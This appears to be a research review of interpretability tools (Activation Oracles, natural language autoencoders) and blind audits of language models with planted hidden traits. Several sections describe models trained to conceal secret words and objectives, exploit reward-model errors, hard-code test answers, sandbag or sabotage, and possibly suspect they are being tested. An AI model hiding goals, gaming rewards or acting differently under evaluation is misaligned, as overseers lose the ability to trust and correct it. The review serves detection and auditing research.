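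Karvonen and colleagues found a similar weakness in the models they trained on their own version of the shuffled facts. The models correctly answered more than 80 per cent of open questions like those in their training, but only about 55 per cent when the same questions called for a yes or no, where guessing would have scored 50 per cent.

Neither explanation accounts for the results of Li and colleagues' reverse test. They trained the verbalizer on the invented facts and used an ordinary Llama 3 that had never encountered them as the target. A faithful verbalizer should therefore score zero, and poor generalisation could only lower the scores. The LatentQA verbalizer scored between 0.12 and 0.45, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes scored between 0.24 and 0.50.

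They had also trained both models on the invented facts. Averaging their results over the six attributes gives:

| Method | Both models trained on the facts | Only the verbalizer trained on them |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA verbalizer | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Patchscopes | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The scores are about the same whether or not the target knows anything about these people. In terms of the lie-detector example, the likelihood ratio between "the target knows this" and "the target doesn't" is close to 1. Some correct answers may be lucky guesses, because a random pick from ten values is right a tenth of the time. But the target had never seen the invented words, so they must have come from the verbalizer.

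These experiments used models with 8 billion parameters and mostly direct questions with short answers. Li and colleagues don't conclude that verbalizers are useless, but suggest testing them on inputs to which the target and the verbalizer would respond differently. If the verbalizer's answer moves towards the target's when it gets the target's activations, the verbalizer is probably reading information from those activations.

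### The case for Activation Oracles

Karvonen and colleagues think earlier verbalizers had too little variety in their training and were tested on tasks too similar to it. They train on many kinds of question and then test on very different tasks. Their verbalizers learn only from the activations of unaltered models. In the main tests, they read activations from models that were further trained to hide a fact or behave badly, and the prompt gives no clue about what changed.

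In one test, 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B each learned to hint at a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", without ever saying it. The researchers told each copy to reveal its word, stored the activations from this prompt, and asked the oracle what the word was. The oracle was right 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that reads a model's internal states.

The oracle's accuracy of 21 per cent is fairly strong evidence that it drew information about the secret word from the activations, at least in some copies. All 20 copies get the same demand, so an oracle that only recovered the text would have no basis for answering differently for each. If it always gave the same word, based on its own idea of a likely secret, it would be right for one copy in 20, or 5 per cent of the time.

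Two further tests used other secrets. In the first, a 70-billion-parameter Llama follows an encoded instruction that it has learned not to reveal. The oracle recovered the instruction 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier internal method, but clever prompting alone did better than both. In the second, the model had learned the user's gender and learned to deny knowing it. The oracle again beat the earlier internal methods.

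Karvonen and colleagues also trained six models to give bad advice on money, medicine or extreme sports. They ran each model and its original on the same harmless request, a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and gave the oracle the difference between the two sets of activations. An auditing agent based on GPT-5 read the oracle's descriptions and guessed what the model had been trained on. Its average grade was 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying the subject but not that the advice was bad. An existing method that needs tuning for each task got the same grade, and agents without access to the activations did slightly worse. Only one of the six models misbehaved much outside its subject, so a higher grade may have been impossible for the rest.

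Varied training seems to help. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and test, training on all three kinds of example gave the best results. Karvonen and colleagues also kept the total at 400,000 examples but replaced some of the questions with word-prediction exercises, which improved most of the scores.

Karvonen and colleagues then repeated the PersonaQA experiment with shuffled facts about 100 people. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without oracle training to about 14 per cent with the full training. It reached 35 per cent on Claude Haiku 3.5, though the extra variety in the training made no clear difference there, and they aren't sure why accuracy was so much higher on Claude. Stereotypes can't explain these scores, since the facts are shuffled. Better guessing might explain some of the improvement, because an oracle that has learned to give short, popular answers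 will sometimes be right about a favourite sport. Running the same oracle on the original model with the same names would measure how often that happens.

On the yes-or-no version, some oracles were more accurate than the models whose activations they read. This is hard to explain unless those activations contained facts that the models couldn't use when answering yes-or-no questions.

So Li and colleagues' results don't carry over to every verbalizer, and Activation Oracles sometimes read facts that exist only in the target. This doesn't show that any particular answer was read from the target. In a summary Anthropic published, the team concedes that oracles may be too expressive. An oracle could combine several things the target had noticed about a user, infer that the user is Irish, and report this as the target's conclusion even if the target never drew it. The tuned lens can likewise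 report conclusions its target hasn't reached.

### Vague answers and confident inventions

Planted secrets are also a favourable case, because training a model on one narrow thing can leave an unusually clear trace. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) reports that on other problems, many answers from the public oracles for Qwen3 were too vague to be wrong. When the researchers pressed for details, the oracles often made them up with complete confidence. The oracles were also at or near chance on all three tests in which recovering nearby text couldn't help.

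In the first of these, the target got an arithmetic problem and the oracle had to predict the target's answer before the target wrote any of it. The oracle gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was. In the second, a user's stated preference had changed the target's answer, but the target's written reasoning never mentioned the user. The oracle couldn't reliably tell these cases from ones without that influence.

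The third test used problems that were missing a necessary piece of information. The researchers picked neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that the target had written for both complete and incomplete problems. Because the words are identical, an oracle that only recovers text should give the same answer for both, while one that reads the target's state should be able to tell them apart. The tested oracle gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases. As with PersonaQA, part of the failure could come from the target, because its activations at those words may not register that information is missing.

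The oracles did better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. To find out how, the researchers edited the earlier reasoning so that the model backtracked for a different reason, without changing the words whose activations the oracle received. When the oracle changed its explanation correctly, it mostly repeated a keyword from just before those words.

They also asked about subjects that Chinese models censor, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The oracle was a copy of Qwen and had learned about these events from the same training data. On some questions, it revealed more without activations than with them. Running the oracle without activations is an easy check that would catch many answers drawn from the oracle's own knowledge, and the researchers recommend it for every future evaluation. The opposite error is also possible. *When Activation Oracles Learn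 Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) found that a verbalizer built from a model that withholds information can withhold it too.

The oracles could still do some things in these tests. They could detect that someone was steering the target, slightly before its text showed it. They could also choose between plausible reasons for backtracking and predict neighbouring words, which is close to what most of their training rewards.

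### Better oracles and AObench

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) argues that some of the near-chance results come from how researchers scored the answers. Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question. If an oracle gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 when the user influenced the target and 0.1 when the user didn't, it will answer "No" every time and be right half the time. But its probabilities separate the cases perfectly, so its AUROC is 1. On a test of this kind, Bauer and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.83 for an original oracle.

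This is a good reason not to dismiss oracles based on accuracy alone. It may not explain the whole disagreement, because the earlier researchers reported an AUROC of only 0.60 on their own small set of examples. A high AUROC also can't show whether the oracle read the target's state or worked out the answer from the recovered text.

The amount of input also matters. Bauer and colleagues asked the oracle why a model was about to backtrack. Its answers scored 1.26 out of 5 when it had only the last activation and 2.10 when it had the last 50, which beat an ordinary Qwen given the full text. The comparison with this text-only model is more informative than the AUROC because the text-only model had all the words that the oracle could have recovered.

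Bauer and colleagues think the LatentQA questions encourage guessing, because the activations often don't contain the answer. They replaced those questions with ones about the target model's own reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a chain of thought in two and writes a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the target's activations on that text. The right answer depends on what the target went on to write, whereas LatentQA's answers were guessed from an instruction. Sonnet still decides which questions are hard to answer from the text, and a good reader might predict the next steps of an argument anyway.

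They also trained the oracle on text that the target had written, gave it activations from five neighbouring layers, and doubled the strength of the inserted vectors. To measure the effect, they built AObench, which tests for vagueness, invented details and secrets planted in models. It is meant to limit how much text inversion can help. On its overall scale, where guessing scores 0, the new questions alone raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310, and all the changes together raised it to 0.435.

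Bauer and colleagues describe the improved oracles as substantially more usable but only marginally more capable. The score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205. The oracles at first invented details more often, probably because more specific answers give them more chances to be wrong. With the remaining changes, the score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8 to 84.6 per cent. The improved oracles still often invent things, and further training on a set of narrow tasks never made them better than simple linear probes.

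AObench has a possible shared-judge problem, because a language model wrote the new training questions and language models grade many of the answers. Planted secrets are a useful safeguard, because anyone can check whether the secret word was "moon". Bauer and colleagues warn that the grades are noisy and depend on the wording of the questions. They expect natural language autoencoders, which don't need written answers, to eventually provide a better basis for training oracles.

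An auditor who doesn't know the secret also needs a way to judge which answers to trust. Bauer and colleagues asked the oracle for the secret word ten times and kept its answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. This left 19.4 per cent of the cases, and the oracle was right in 94.3 per cent of those, compared with 46.6 per cent without the filter. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of estimating confidence with four oracles on the same kind of task. For free-text answers, agreement over 20 samples worked best. If the auditor could list the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each word directly worked better.

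Requiring agreement across repeated answers can filter out made-up answers that vary each time, but not a wrong answer that the oracle gives consistently because of its prior knowledge. For example, if the target model has learned that a person named Ahmed Hassan comes from Italy, an oracle that guesses from names might still answer "Egypt" ten times out of ten.

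## Explanations trained by reconstruction from another model's guesses

An Activation Oracle learns from questions with written answers, so somebody has to decide which answers are right. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, instead train one model, the verbalizer, to describe an activation and a second, the reconstructor, to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Nobody needs to know in advance what the activation contains. But in an earlier stage of training, both models learn from Claude's guesses about what a language model might be thinking, so the method avoids depending on written labels only if the reconstruction stage corrects those guesses.

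### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build both models from copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation $z$, usually a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from. It reads $z$ and outputs a vector $\hat{h}(z)$. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two vectors, after rescaling every activation to length 1:

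$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(z) \rVert^2$$

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

A reconstructor that always outputs the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If outputting the average gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the autoencoder scores 0.7.

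The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. The reward does not require an explanation to be true or even readable. A penalty for drifting from the style of the first stage helps keep the text in ordinary English.

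The first stage is necessary because a plain copy of the target model has never encountered an activation in place of a word, and responds with nonsense. In some early runs without this stage, the explanations turned into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut off passages of mostly ordinary text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features that matter most for predicting what comes next. They tell Claude to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. For a passage on Korean history that stops partway through "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty", Claude wrote that the dynasty's name was incomplete. They then train the verbalizer to produce Claude's guess from the activation, and the reconstructor to do the reverse.

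Claude sees only the passage, so its guess about the model's thoughts is a description of the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. They hoped the biases would be milder for ordinary text than for chats, where Claude might try to second-guess an assistant's motives, but they did not study this carefully.

Slava Chalnev had independently invented a similar method two months earlier. *Cycle consistent activation oracles* says its outputs are often plausible but "usually guesses about the context" around the activation.

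### Anthropic's evidence and its limits

The Claude autoencoders scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. Over the same period, the explanations became more useful on five tests with known answers, though some gains were small. On a classification test, the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83 to 86 per cent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five tests, so they are mainly useful for comparing autoencoders.

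The case studies give stronger evidence because the team checked them by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations described the user as a Russian speaker long before the reply began, sometimes before the prompt contained any obvious clue. The team then searched the training data and found prompts translated into English whose answers were still in the original language. The verbalizer had no access to the search results, so their agreement with its explanations is good evidence that the explanations reflected something real.

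The team also looked for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, the explanations indicated this suspicion on 26 per cent of problems in a well-known coding benchmark and in less than 1 per cent of real conversations. The rate changed as expected when the team made test prompts more realistic or steered the model towards or away from thinking about tests.

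In a separate exercise, an AI auditor found a model's planted motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with an autoencoder and in less than 3 per cent without one. The autoencoder's verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so its answers may have come from information about the motive already in its own weights.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations contained many false claims about the text, and that training did not reduce them. For Opus 4.6, 64 per cent of claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28 per cent of claims about people or things and 24 per cent of claims about details. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. The researchers also warn that the verbalizer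 may infer things that the activation does not contain. Anthropic therefore advises reading explanations for their themes and confirming findings independently.

### Changing Claude's guesses

An experiment in the summer of 2026 tested how much the final explanations depend on the first stage. The researchers used Anthropic's code to train autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only what they asked Claude to write. With ordinary guesses, the autoencoder scored 0.70, compared with the 0.75 Anthropic had reached using five times as many documents.

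They first added the same sentence to every guess: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the first stage, the verbalizer reliably ended its explanations with this sentence. The sentence disappeared completely within the first 100 of about 780 reinforcement learning steps. A sentence that is the same for every activation doesn't help the reconstructor tell activations apart, and it uses up some of the 150 tokens allowed in each explanation.

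Next they asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the guesses themselves. One guess compared the structure of a list to "Carthage's legendary merchant networks". The Carthage theme was harder to remove, but only 9 per cent of explanations mentioned Carthage after 100 steps, and 0.6 per cent after 200. At the end of training, 2 of 1,000 explanations still mentioned it, but neither expressed affection for it. Carthage College was one such reference.

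Reinforcement learning can therefore remove a bias that doesn't help with reconstruction. A bias that varies with the text may be harder to remove. If Claude tended to describe models as suspicious whenever a prompt looked like a test, the word "suspicious" would give the reconstructor information about the prompt, whether or not the model was suspicious.

In the third version, Claude had to identify the important features and then write false statements related to them. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the fourteenth century. To compare the resulting autoencoder with the ordinary one, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 grade each claim in both autoencoders' explanations of 1,000 new texts, with partial credit for partly true claims. They called the true claims "plausible", because a claim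 can be true of the text without being a correct account of the model's thoughts.

| | Ordinary guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, reconstructor given Claude's guesses | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained, whole autoencoder after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the first stage | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

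By the end, the two autoencoders reconstructed activations almost equally well, although one made about eleven times as many plausible claims as the other. No one could tell from the reconstruction scores alone which one had learned from deliberate falsehoods. Reinforcement learning made the false-guess autoencoder slightly more truthful but removed nearly two-thirds of the ordinary one's plausible claims.

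More than 90 per cent of the claims were implausible in both autoencoders, so the experiment did not compare one that made mostly true claims with one that made mostly false claims. A highly accurate set of explanations might still reconstruct better than either.

### Why false explanations can reconstruct well

Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when told to make everything up. The false guess about the textile workshop still noted that the passage ended with "wheat". Each activation comes from the last token of a passage, so that word probably matters more than anything else in the explanation. *Some observations about NLA explanations* describes a test of this in which removing the explanation's final paragraph, which covers the last token, ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two paragraphs hardly affected it.

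To check this, the researchers trained another autoencoder using only the last paragraph of Claude's ordinary guesses. It scored 0.67 after 540 steps, compared with 0.70 for the full version. The two paragraphs about theme and structure, which readers would probably find most interesting, seem to have added very little to the score.

The false statements may also have been informative. Claude chose them to be related to the text, so a made-up history of a craft is a good sign that the passage is about crafts. The reconstructor could learn this connection even if the history is false. The experiment doesn't show how much each factor contributed to the result. Training with false guesses that also misquote the last word would help to separate them.

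A quick follow-up showed that the explanation need not resemble a description. The researchers trained the verbalizer to quote the last 64 tokens, making text inversion the explicit goal. It quoted poorly after the first stage, and the autoencoder scored only 0.19. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 0.67, though the quotations were still mostly invented. For a passage on palaeolithic diets, the verbalizer wrote a rambling paragraph about a diet cookbook, but the last word was correct.

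These results come from a small and fairly old model, a small dataset and apparently a single run of each kind. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder made far more true claims, despite a lower reconstruction score of 0.61. Claude both wrote the guesses and graded the claims, so it might have been more generous to explanations in its own usual style. That possible bias is less worrying here than it would be for claims about a model's thoughts, because anyone can check these claims against the text. A different judge, DeepSeek, also gave a similar figure for the Qwen autoencoder that Anthropic released, finding support in the text for only 7.4 per cent of the claims.

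### Testing for a private code

If the reconstructor can learn what a false statement stands for, the two models may develop a private code. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) looked for such codes in very small models trained on simple stories. Each story gives a person's name, a place and an object, and later an activity and an ending. Dingeto took activations from the middle of the story, before the activity, so it was always clear what an activation could contain.

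To see whether the reconstructor relies on a claim $c$, Dingeto changes that claim to a false alternative (or a different one, if it was already false) and measures how much the reconstruction score $r$ falls:

$$\Delta r(c) = r(z) - r(z_{\text{changed}})$$

In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer placed her at a market with a mirror, and the score was 0.94 out of 1. Changing "market" reduced the score by 0.10 and changing "mirror" by 0.11, while changing the correct name reduced it by only 0.01, so the reconstructor was relying on the false words. It relied even more on the claim that Mia went on to paint, although the model had not yet reached that part of the story.

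Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded explanations, reordered their bullet points and translated them into French, and found that reconstruction got only slightly worse. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order. But paraphrasing would probably not expose a code in which "market" stands for "forest", because the French word for market can stand for "forest" too.

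Dingeto's solution is to replace the reconstructor with one that has never seen the verbalizer's outputs. For the parts of the stories where the pair had developed codes, 53 to 89 per cent of claims affected the original reconstructor, but only 8 to 23 per cent affected the independent one. True claims still affected the independent reconstructor, so it was not simply worse at reconstruction. All five pairs trained in the standard way had developed codes.

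The replacement reconstructor must also be independent of the first stage. If Claude's false guesses already connect Portuguese fishing villages with Latin American crafts, a second reconstructor trained on the same guesses will learn the same connection. Its reconstructions would then match those of the first, and the test would not detect the code.

Dingeto found a different problem in the Qwen autoencoder that Anthropic released. Activations could be reconstructed well from its explanations, but changing a specific claim noticeably affected the reconstruction for only about 2 per cent of the 1,517 claims tested. The true figure is probably higher, because the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. Paraphrasing the explanations preserved 89 per cent of the reconstruction score, while hiding their content words preserved only 4 per cent. The score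 seems to depend on the general subject of the text, and even a probe could not recover most of the specific facts from the activation.

As a remedy, Dingeto trains the target model itself to keep chosen information readable. Small linear classifiers predict the information from an activation, and their errors count towards the model's training loss. In the story models, new verbalizers then reported the chosen facts almost perfectly, and no codes appeared in five runs. On Pythia-160M, the chosen information was which of 64 words had recently appeared, and the share of true claims rose from 6 to about 44 per cent. A separate probe distinguished true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training.

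This makes claims easier to check, but researchers again have to choose in advance what to look for, which removes much of the autoencoder's appeal. Words outside the chosen set were no easier to check than before. When Dingeto removed the classifiers and continued training, the information became much less readable within a few hundred steps. Changing the activation barely affected the model's behaviour, so the model may not use the information even when it is readable.

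### When better reconstruction brings more false claims

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured false claims throughout training. They retrained autoencoders for three open models and had DeepSeek compare each claim with the source text. As reconstruction improved, the explanations contained more unsupported claims and more writing defects. The correlation between the reconstruction score and an index of both problems was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. The score and the index both tend to rise during training, so these correlations can't show that better reconstruction requires more false claims. On Anthropic's Claude models, the rate of false claims had stayed about the same.

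The explanations were still informative. Given only an explanation from one of the four autoencoders that Anthropic released, DeepSeek picked the text's real continuation from ten options at least 96 per cent of the time. Yet between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims in those explanations had no support in the text. One text gave the real name of a singer who used a stage name. An explanation correctly indicated that the text was about someone's real name, but it included several made-up names for the person. A reader could guess how such a text continues and still be misled about who it concerns. These scores also measure only what the explanations convey about the text. Autoencoders have shown no benefit on the harder test of predicting how a model will behave on altered prompts.

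Lek and colleagues identify one reason why the reward can ignore true information. Both $h$ and the reconstruction $u$ have length 1, so the squared distance between them is $2 - 2\,u \cdot h$. Averaged over all the activations that fit an explanation, this becomes

$$2 - 2\,u \cdot \mu$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of those activations. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The mean is zero, so every reconstruction has an average error of 2. If the explanation correctly states that the direction is east or west, the mean is still zero and the error is still 2. The explanation has ruled out half the possibilities and earned nothing for it.

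Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy points north-east and the explanation narrows the true direction to east or west, the reconstructor can infer that it is east. The reward averages the explanation's benefit over many amounts of noise. Here are their results after training, in per cent. The classification scores measure how often DeepSeek could identify properties of the text, such as its topic or tense, from the explanation.

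| Target model | Unsupported claims, standard | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Classification, standard | Classification, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7 | 71.9 | 79.7 | 80.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8 | 60.8 | 84.2 | 83.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3 | 72.8 | 77.5 | 78.4 |

This is a clear improvement without much loss of information, although most claims are still unsupported. Flow-NLA was slightly worse on two of the three models at predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. The new reward doesn't check claims against the text either. The mathematical argument explains why the new reward can favor more information, but not why the explanations contain fewer falsehoods. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between the runs may have contributed to the improvement.

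Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reward truth directly in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. After 500 steps of normal training, they add 50 steps in which a language model judge rewards claims that the text confirms and penalises claims that it contradicts. The claims became much more accurate. When they used this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and heavily hedged, which is an easy way to avoid being wrong. The judge can check only claims about the text, so the reward does not directly penalise false claims about what the model being explained believes.

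Longer training can also remove useful information from explanations. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether explanations revealed when a book was written, and whether they mentioned a plausible method for solving a maths problem. Both scores rose during the first 100 steps and then fell, while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer was replacing this information with details that helped more with reconstruction.

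### Identifying an activation without describing it

Explanations can depend on the activation and still be mostly false. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models each trained to conceal a different word. On identical prompts containing none of these words, the explanations named the model's own secret word at 12 to 25 per cent of positions and another model's at no more than 2.8 per cent. Text inversion can't explain this difference, just as it can't explain how the Activation Oracles named secret words.

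An explanation can contain information about an activation without describing it correctly. Chalnev found that an explanation could pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev took this mainly as confirmation that the training worked, "not that the descriptions are good".

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, develop this into a general objection. They divide an explanation into a part that identifies the activation and a part that characterises what it does. In the explanation "The text claims that penguins can fly, and the model knows this is false," the first half may be enough for the reconstructor to find roughly the right vector. A lie-detector team wants to know the second half, but training rewards it only if it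 moves the reconstruction closer to the activation, and a false statement could do that just as well. They compare this to a witness who describes a suspect well enough for the police to pick them out, but whose account of what the suspect did remains unchecked.

The strongest evidence against them comes from editing explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the end of the line, the explanation mentioned a rabbit, the rhyme the model went on to use. They changed the explanation to mention a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference between the two vectors:

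$$\Delta = \hat{h}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \hat{h}(z_{\text{original}})$$

When they added this difference vector to the model's activation with enough strength, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and often chose "mouse" or "house" instead. This could simply mean that the vector makes the word "mouse" more likely.

A second example avoids that problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered the model with the difference between the two reconstructions. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than when it was steered with a random vector. The edit didn't mention a preference for odd numbers, so the effect fits the meaning of the changed words, and those words clearly affect the reconstructor's output.

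The effects were fragile. Steering towards "mouse" worked about half the time. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it worked on Haiku 3.5. The result with even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

Šekrst and Geld accept that characterising words can change the reconstruction. They reply that the evidence here came from the model's behaviour, and that a false description would have had the same reconstruction score if it led to the same vector. The edit may also have worked like a new instruction in the prompt. The activation would then have a causal role, but it could represent the instructions or a tendency to give certain answers rather than a belief about rewards.

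This reply seems right about the editing test. The reconstructor has learned to turn "even numbers are penalised" into a vector that affects the model. Adding that vector might change the model's answers even if the original activation contained nothing about rewards and the verbalizer had made up its explanation. A stricter test would be an interchange intervention, which would replace the activation's value along the supposed reward direction with the value from a prompt without a reward. This should have no effect if the original activation contained nothing about rewards.

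Šekrst and Geld propose that researchers test a sample of characterising claims by intervention and report them separately from claims that only identify the activation. They also propose publishing the error rate for claims that can be checked, as a minimum estimate for the others, and requiring more evidence where a mistake would have serious consequences. Editing the explanation makes the intervention tests fairly easy. If changing a claim doesn't affect the reconstruction, the score is no evidence for that claim. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether it behaves as the claim predicts.

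They are less optimistic about claims that a model suspects a test. Anthropic's three checks showed that something in the activations differs between tests and ordinary use. But a state that tracked only how artificial a prompt looks could respond to real and simulated tasks, and to more realistic wording, in the same way as a suspicion of being tested. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need artificial-looking prompts that the model has good reason to think are real, and natural-looking prompts that it has good reason to think are tests.

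## Predicting behaviour and finding hidden traits

When an interpretability tool describes a model as suspecting that it is being tested, the description is hard to check because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers can instead test the tool on questions whose answers they know or can measure, and keep those answers from the person or AI agent using it. In a blind audit, they train a hidden trait into a model and ask auditors to find it. In a prediction test, they ask users whether editing a prompt will change the model's behaviour, then make the edit and measure what happens. Users who don't know the answer can't read it into an ambiguous output. The tool gets credit only if users do better with it than without it.

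### The first audit and its replay by AI agents

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known blind audit in 2025. They trained a model to exploit errors in a reward model, which scores answers during training in place of human raters, and to conceal this objective. They then asked four teams to find the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. The available techniques included sparse autoencoders, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) states that teams identified the objective by inspecting active features.

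With four teams and one model, the audit can't show how much any single tool contributed. The teams couldn't repeat it once they knew the answer, but AI agents can, because researchers can start each run afresh. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent working alone found the same hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42 per cent. The researchers considered interpretability tools and a search of the training data key to the agent's success. But they had developed the agent on this audit, and they warn that the results may not carry over to other audits.

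### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test by training each of 14 traits, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, into four copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Two copies learned the trait from conversations that display it, and two from 40,000 invented documents about a model that has it. All four then learned not to admit to the trait. Half of the models only imitated answers that don't reveal it, while the other half also learned from confessions marked as bad examples.

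The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target, and in each condition it gets one extra tool. At the end it submits ten guesses, and a language model checks whether any of them matches the trait. Each combination of target and tool had 16 runs.

The agent found the trait in 35.5 per cent of runs with chat alone. The most useful tools, which didn't read activations, had another model write many varied prompts for the target. They raised the success rate to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent.

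Five tools used the target's internal states: Activation Oracles, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and two kinds of steering. They helped most on models that had learned the trait from documents and learned to conceal it by imitation, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made almost no difference if the trait came from conversations instead. On models that had also learned from bad examples, they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Steering towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent, partly because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

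One model had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an Activation Oracle. It did so in 15 with each of two prompting tools, so finding the trait did not require reading activations. This model was also one of the 12, out of 56, on which the team developed its tools. All 12 came from the half that learned concealment by imitation, the same half in which the internal tools helped. Some of that gain may therefore come from the tuning.

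These rates depend on the agent as well as the tool. One model cheats on programming tasks by hard-coding the test answers. The autoencoder showed features about competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the trait. An agent with ten guesses could also sometimes name a trait by chance. Running the agent on the unaltered Llama and comparing its guesses with each trait would show how often this happens.

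All 56 models have something to find, so the agent is not penalised for suspecting every model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included three harmless models with misleading habits. In the first phase, auditors flagged all three and classified only one of the five models correctly. Auditors did better in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), where the saboteurs had not learned to hide. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models.

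### The same trait, trained in different ways

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method affects how easily a tool can find a hidden trait. They gave small models one of three harmless traits: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted each one until the models showed a given trait about equally often, so that the strength of the trait could explain little of the difference in how easily a tool found it.

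They made 61 models this way, then trained others to imitate their answers. An AI investigator using Activation Oracles identified the trait 41.1 per cent of the time in the original models and 16.3 per cent in the imitators. Among the imitators, the rate was 28.9 per cent if their teachers had learned the trait from example conversations and 5.6 per cent if their teachers had learned it from pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers suggest that the original training texts were stylistically odd and left a trace in the activations. An imitator is trained only on its teacher's ordinary answers, so it would not pick up that trace.

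They also tried to make a trait more realistic by altering part of a model's original training data instead of adding a training stage at the end. The oracles' success rate on these models was 10.8 per cent. The ranking of the other methods changed with the trait, the tool and the base model. Even replacing the submarine data with newly generated examples made that trait harder to find. All these models had only about a billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones.

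Planting a trait in a model can also change the model in unintended ways. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an error in their training data had trained many of their models to continue past their own reply and write the user's next message. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. If they had missed the error, a tool might have distinguished the altered models from ordinary ones by this behaviour, without detecting the planted trait.

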